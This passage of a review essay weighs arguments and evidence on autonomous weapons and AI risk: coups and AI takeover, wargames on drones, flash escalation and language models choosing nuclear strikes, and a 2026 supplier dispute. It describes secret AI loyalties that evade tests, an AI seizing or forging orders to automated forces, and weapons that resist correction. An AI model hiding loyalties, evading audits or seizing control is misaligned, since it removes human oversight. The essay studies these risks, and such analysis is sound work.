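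Habryka objected more broadly that laws and treaties suit some problems badly, because they have to be simple and withstand parties who look for loopholes. He thought most regulation did more harm than good, and he had not seen Aguirre's organisation, FLI, make a careful case that regulating autonomous weapons would be an exception. He also argued that if people concerned about AI campaigned for a bad rule on weapons, governments would have less reason to trust them later on more important rules.

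Aguirre saw no reason to think that one agreement uses up the goodwill needed for another. He expected each agreement to create precedents and procedures that make the next one easier. If he had to choose, he would prefer a treaty on powerful AI to one on weapons, but he doubted that anyone would face that choice. He also argued that armed forces will adopt some policy on autonomous weapons even without a treaty, and that certain policies, such as giving up autonomous weapons of mass destruction, make much less sense for a country whose rivals have not agreed to do the same.

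Aguirre then named the Biological Weapons Convention and the Outer Space Treaty as agreements that had done almost nothing but good. Habryka answered that legal experts he had interviewed found the space treaty so ambiguous that they did not expect it to hold up. Neither example is much evidence about goodwill, where the question is whether one treaty makes the next easier or harder to get. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence on that. Even if Pace and Habryka are right, their arguments show only that a treaty is a poor remedy. The weapons could still make a loss of control to AI more likely or more harmful.

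### Soldiers who can refuse

The claim that an AI has other routes to power leaves out the fact that human soldiers sometimes refuse orders. A ruler who wants to shoot protesters or dissolve a parliament needs many others to carry out the order. The novelist Daniel Suarez made this point in a TED talk summarised in *Near-Term Risk*, an early LessWrong post. He argued that autonomous weapons would let a few people concentrate a great deal of power and would ruin the checks between governments and their people.

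A commenter on an earlier sceptical post by Bogosian argued that fully autonomous weapons might free a regime from needing the consent of the people it rules, because it could easily crush all dissent. Bogosian was not persuaded. He thought that most violent uprisings in history had been unjustified, that police rarely need lethal force to control a protest, and that a government fighting rebels needs local informants and legitimacy, which robots cannot supply. He conceded that an army of AGI robots could let leaders put down a rebellion without worrying about the loyalty of soldiers and police, but he considered this too speculative to plan around.

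*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI plotting to take over. States now need their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives governments a reason to look after them. Countries that live off oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. AI could put every state in a similar position.

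Kulveit and colleagues identify two ways in which human soldiers and police limit a government's power. A government cannot do too much harm to the population from which it draws them, because they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Units and individuals can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both checks, and AI surveillance could let a state stop unrest before it puts real pressure on the government. States would adopt these systems anyway, partly because they fear falling behind their rivals.

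In this account, people lose control because AI replaces them across society, and autonomous weapons make that loss harder to undo. Citizens may realise that their votes and work no longer count for much and that AI systems in effect make the important decisions. Revolt has been the last resort in such situations, and it often succeeds because the army refuses to fire. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises a group of scenarios that includes *Gradual Disempowerment*, and identifies their shared assumption that technological progress in AI continues without interruption while people lose power. A major war or a revolution could interrupt that progress, but automated security forces would make a successful revolution less likely.

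Forethought's report deals with something much faster. Mature democracies rarely see military coups, its authors argue, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Machines that fully replace soldiers would take away this protection, and the report describes four ways to exploit that:

- A head of state could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey him. If the army deploys them in a hurry, nobody may have settled whether his orders outrank the law.
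- The developer of the systems could give them a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect, and each generation of AI could pass it on to the next.
- Someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else could seize the robots, especially if most of them share the same software and therefore the same flaws.
- A company or an official could secretly build a new force in automated factories, with no human workers to raise the alarm.

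All but the last of these require the state to have already automated part of its own forces. The plotters would not need to control all of them, since some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions that could keep other units from intervening.

The scenarios assume AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design and hacking, and robots that can do everything a soldier does. A drone that chooses its own target cannot occupy a capital or run a prison. The report also describes coups without autonomous weapons. In one, officers hack an AI adviser that most of the military relies on, and it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Human soldiers could still refuse to take part, but they have been misled about what everyone else is doing.

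Like a human coup leader, an AI that captured an automated army or sent it forged orders would not face soldiers who might question those orders. A human coup might give an AI that opportunity. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust the AI to seize power and cannot easily use people to keep it under control. If the AI secretly has goals of its own, the plotter has removed the people who might have stopped it. The commenter added that if the AI handed power back to the plotter, this would be a sign that alignment was working. The danger of a second takeover therefore depends on hidden misalignment, and a plotter who suspected it would be less likely to go ahead.

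Weapons could be programmed to refuse illegal orders, but Aguirre pointed out in 2020 that a weapon able to disobey its user might also resist correction when it is wrong. He also warned that building weapons that cannot disobey "removes an existing barrier to unconscionable military acts". Forethought accepts some risk of AI resisting correction in order to keep that barrier. It wants military AI to follow the law and sometimes to refuse an order even when a leader insists it is legal. This protects against a would-be dictator, but it also means trusting the AI's judgement over its commander's, which would be a serious mistake if the AI were misaligned.

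Their other proposals, which avoid this problem, are to divide command so that no one person can direct enough military AI for a coup, to buy systems from several independent suppliers, and to audit those systems for secret loyalties. Dividing command seems the most promising, since it gives people back the power to refuse. But orders that need several officers' approval take longer, which is a military disadvantage in the race described in the 2023 paper. Armies could limit the delays by requiring several approvals only for large deployments and for any use of force at home, where there is usually more time.

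### What the weapons would add to a takeover

Autonomous weapons could matter in three separate ways: by making an AI takeover possible, by making one easier or quicker, or by making a loss of control deadlier.

The sceptics are right that an AI could seize power without an existing robot army. None of their opponents has shown that it would need one, and Forethought's own scenarios include ways to do without. An AI capable enough to take over a country's automated forces might well be capable enough to seize power without them.

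Even the sceptic who called autonomous weapons unnecessary for a takeover granted that they would make one easier. How much they help depends on the AI's other options. Suppose, for illustration, that control of automated forces would rescue 30 percent of the takeover attempts that would otherwise fail. A superintelligence that would succeed 90 percent of the time without the weapons would then succeed 93 percent of the time, while a weaker system's chance would rise from 10 percent to 37 percent. The sceptics mostly have the superintelligence in mind, and their indifference to weapons is reasonable in that case. It is much less reasonable for dangerous AI that humans could still defeat. Such systems would probably come first, so the weapons could also make a takeover feasible sooner.

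The argument that human soldiers might refuse orders supports the claim that automated forces would make a takeover easier. It is also a reason to think a takeover would be harder to reverse. It does not show that automated forces would cause an AI to seek power.

The sceptic conceded that a ban would make one kind of failure less deadly, and Hendrycks and colleagues, arguing the other side, say much the same. But a deadlier failure need not end in extinction. Vold and Harris point out that a direct extinction risk has to be able to reach everyone, and that even a nuclear war would be more likely to cause extinction through its after-effects than through the explosions. Drones would have even more difficulty reaching everyone, since someone or something has to build, move and supply them wherever people live, whereas a pathogen spreads by itself. Autonomous weapons therefore add fairly little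 to the other means a capable AI could use to cause extinction.

Autonomous weapons matter more if the fear is permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but can never take back control. To keep control, a ruler or an AI has to suppress resistance for decades. A plague is of little use for that, but an automated force that reliably carries out orders would be well suited to it. Better computer security, the sceptic's preferred measure, would also help by making that force harder to steal, but it would not constrain a head of state who already controls such a force.

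## Evidence on whether automation makes war likelier, faster and harder to refuse

Two incidents in 2015 fit Bogosian's suggestion that leaders have less to avenge when only machines are destroyed. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The incidents may have differed in other ways, so the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran wargames in which only the type of aircraft changed.

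### Drones and the decision to retaliate

For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team played a US military planning cell and had 30 minutes to propose a response after a fictional state's missile brought down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that they had lost a Predator drone, while the other three had lost a crewed plane and the four people aboard.

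All three teams that lost a plane and its crew proposed military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. One of them agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." If three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes whatever they had lost, the chance that they would be the three with crewed planes is 1 in 35, so luck is a possible but weak explanation.

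Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who on average chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. Presidents may reason similarly. After Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, Donald Trump stressed that nobody had been in it, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike.

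The games are decent evidence for Bogosian's point, but they cover only part of the dispute. A person flew the Predator by remote control, and no live opponent reacted to the teams' plans. More importantly, the games tested how a state responds when it loses a machine. A flash war could begin with a machine killing someone, and the victim's government would have deaths to avenge, as it would after an attack by a crewed aircraft.

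Restraint after a loss may also invite more attacks. In a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg found evidence that leaders who expect little retaliation may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. He does not dispute the 2023 paper's claim that uncrewed weapons make force easier to use. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports that, at an event about his later book, he said drones lower the threshold for starting confrontations and dampen retaliation, making conflicts more frequent but generally less intense.

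Both sides could therefore be right. The risk of a major war depends on how many clashes begin and how likely each one is to escalate. If uncrewed weapons doubled the number of clashes, the risk would still fall as long as each clash became less than half as likely to escalate. Lin-Greenberg's games suggest that the chance of escalation falls for one kind of incident, but they do not show by how much.

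There is more theory than data on whether automation makes clashes more frequent. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, models a confrontation between major powers over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more attractive by improving the chance of success, cutting the economic cost or raising the political benefits of fighting, though the author considers none of these effects guaranteed.

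Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the idea that fewer casualties mean less public opposition at home. The dissertation also reports that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a hypothetical intervention, and that moral arguments mattered most. This finding covers only one scenario in one country, so it cannot refute the idea. Lin-Greenberg cites research in which American presidents, officials and the public were more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft.

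### Escalation at machine speed

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND ran a wargame in which human players commanded AI and autonomous systems (*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, 2020). The speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. The researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals between opponents, especially signals meant to calm a crisis. But one wargame with no slower version for comparison cannot show how often such escalation would happen or whether crewed forces would have escalated too.

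The players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. This gives states a reason to automate that the 2023 paper largely leaves out. A threat is more believable when the person making it cannot easily call it off, so a government might remove human control to impress an opponent even if it gained no speed. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work suggesting that automated nuclear threats may gain credibility in this way.

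The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the 2023 paper's main precedent for a flash war, was less purely a machine failure than the comparison suggests. According to a joint report by the US market regulators, a large investor used an automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. As other traders rapidly passed the contracts among themselves, volume rose and the program sold faster. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded from trading records that high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, did not cause the crash but made it worse.

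The fall in the futures market ended after the exchange's safeguard halted trading for five seconds. The crash illustrates how a careless instruction can interact with fast machines to produce something nobody wanted, but it also suggests that even a very short pause can break the loop. Such a pause would be harder to arrange between armies, because they have no equivalent of an exchange with the authority to stop both sides at once.

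### Language models in nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models in a game assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

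At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline.

Payne's rules explain some of this. Whichever side escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made concessions to an aggressive opponent would therefore lose territory. Each nuclear-level action also had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming more severe than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from such accidents, though in both the model had already chosen an extreme action.

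A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios, varying the country and the wording and asking every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

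The two results are closer than they look, because one is a rate per game and the other is a rate per answer. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, so if each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. The rest of the difference probably comes from rules that reward escalation and opponents that escalate in return.

Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. All five answers to the same question agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States, a gap that might reflect real differences in doctrine. The study had no human comparison group, so it does not show whether officers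 would have done better.

For real command systems, the inconsistency seems more worrying than the rate of nuclear use in either study. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a language model is more likely to advise than to launch. An officer who asks for advice only once would not know that a second answer might have left out the nuclear threat. But a military would probably use a model with its own instructions, documents and restrictions, and Jensen and colleagues say that each such system needs separate testing. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* likewise calls for researchers to calibrate both the AI players and the games before drawing conclusions from them.

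Neither study tests the central claim about flash wars, that people would have no time to intervene. Payne's models waited for each other on every turn, and Jensen and colleagues asked models single questions. *AI as Strategist* comes somewhat closer, with experiments it calls anecdotal. They suggest that AI agents could trade dozens of moves a day, and that even models aware of the danger can be drawn into a spiral of moves and countermoves.

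Payne's accident rule helps explain why the number of moves matters. At the lowest rate, 5 percent per nuclear-level action, at least one accident becomes more likely than not after 14 such actions. That rate is an assumption of the game, and real systems may be much more reliable. But if each move carries a fixed chance of error, a faster exchange reaches its first error sooner and leaves people less time to notice it.

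### Why nuclear command may matter more than drone swarms

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, ask which military uses of AI could kill at least a million people across several regions of the world within a few years. They doubt that drone swarms will do so in the near term, but accept that swarms could cause mass casualties in a city.

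Killing a million people would take two million drones at Aguirre's assumed success rate of 50 percent. In the part of their argument about production, Maas and colleagues cite a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy only about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. The war in Ukraine has made that forecast obsolete, since Ukraine alone now builds millions of drones. Delivering them in several parts of the world against people who have been warned is a harder problem for an attacker, and mass production helps much less with that.

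Nuclear weapons need no such build-up, because the arsenals already exist. Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems could make escalation more likely. This could happen even if no machine had the authority to launch a weapon. For example, a warning system might report an attack that is not happening, or a cyberattack might convince a government that it is about to lose its ability to retaliate.

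These scenarios are hypothetical, but the reasoning is persuasive. The break-even figures for expected deaths suggest that a very small rise in the chance of nuclear war can outweigh many deaths from drones. Drones still matter on this view, because a clash between them could start a crisis in which a nuclear warning system fails.

There is also little evidence about how autonomous weapons behave in combat. The 2023 paper cites an attack in Libya. Maas and colleagues write that a UN report "suggested" that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had attacked fleeing soldiers there fully autonomously. The UN panel's 2021 report was more ambiguous. It said that retreating forces were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by remotely piloted drones or by autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, and that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The Libyan case is evidence that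 such weapons had reached a battlefield, but the report did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself, or that one had killed anybody.

### What happened when a supplier refused

A dispute in Washington in 2026 tested whether a company could limit the use of AI in war when armies might not. The US Department of Defense wanted its AI suppliers to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

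Anthropic did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that they might be critical to national defence, but that current AI systems were not reliable enough to run them. He offered to work with the department to improve their reliability. The department instead named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

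OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours. It accepted lawful use as the general standard and said its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. This limit is weaker than Anthropic's because the department can rewrite its own policy. Anthropic went to court. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

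Competition between companies clearly made the refusal less effective, since the department had another supplier almost at once. The role of rivalry with China is harder to judge. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the department treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, which is close to the reasoning that Hendrycks and colleagues feared. But a government that cared only about winning a race would hesitate to shut out one of its most capable suppliers. Much of the dispute was about whether a private company may limit how an elected government uses its products, and that question would arise even without a foreign rival.

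The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command also fits both explanations. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that an internal memo called for the command, which is to unite the military's drone efforts, to begin operating by October 2027. Rivalry with other states is an obvious motive for creating it. Once it exists, it will also have a budget and staff to defend, which could keep automation going even if the rivalry eased.

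Ukraine is under pressure to automate its weapons because an enemy is already on its territory. *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's deputy prime minister, as saying "We strive for full autonomy." An invaded state has much stronger reasons to accept unreliable weapons than one preparing for a war that may not happen.

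Some scholars think "arms race" is the wrong name for military competition in AI. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that in an arms race, rivals expand their forces or military spending unusually fast, whereas AI accounted for less than 1 percent of the US defence budget. Spending has changed since then, so his figures are a poor guide to 2026. His more lasting point is that AI is a general-purpose technology that armies adopt for many reasons, much as they adopted computers. Yet Scharre also warned that states might cut corners on safety for fear of falling behind. This danger, which the 2023 paper calls an AI race, does not depend on how much anyone spends.

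States may not always have to wait for their rivals before they act more safely. A think tank and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop exercise about American and Chinese uncrewed vehicles in the Pacific (Breaking Defense, 2024). The expert players concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules to prevent collisions and escalation even if China did not. A state gives up far less by following a rule that keeps drones from colliding than by showing restraint in the two-state game, and the rule protects both it and its rival.
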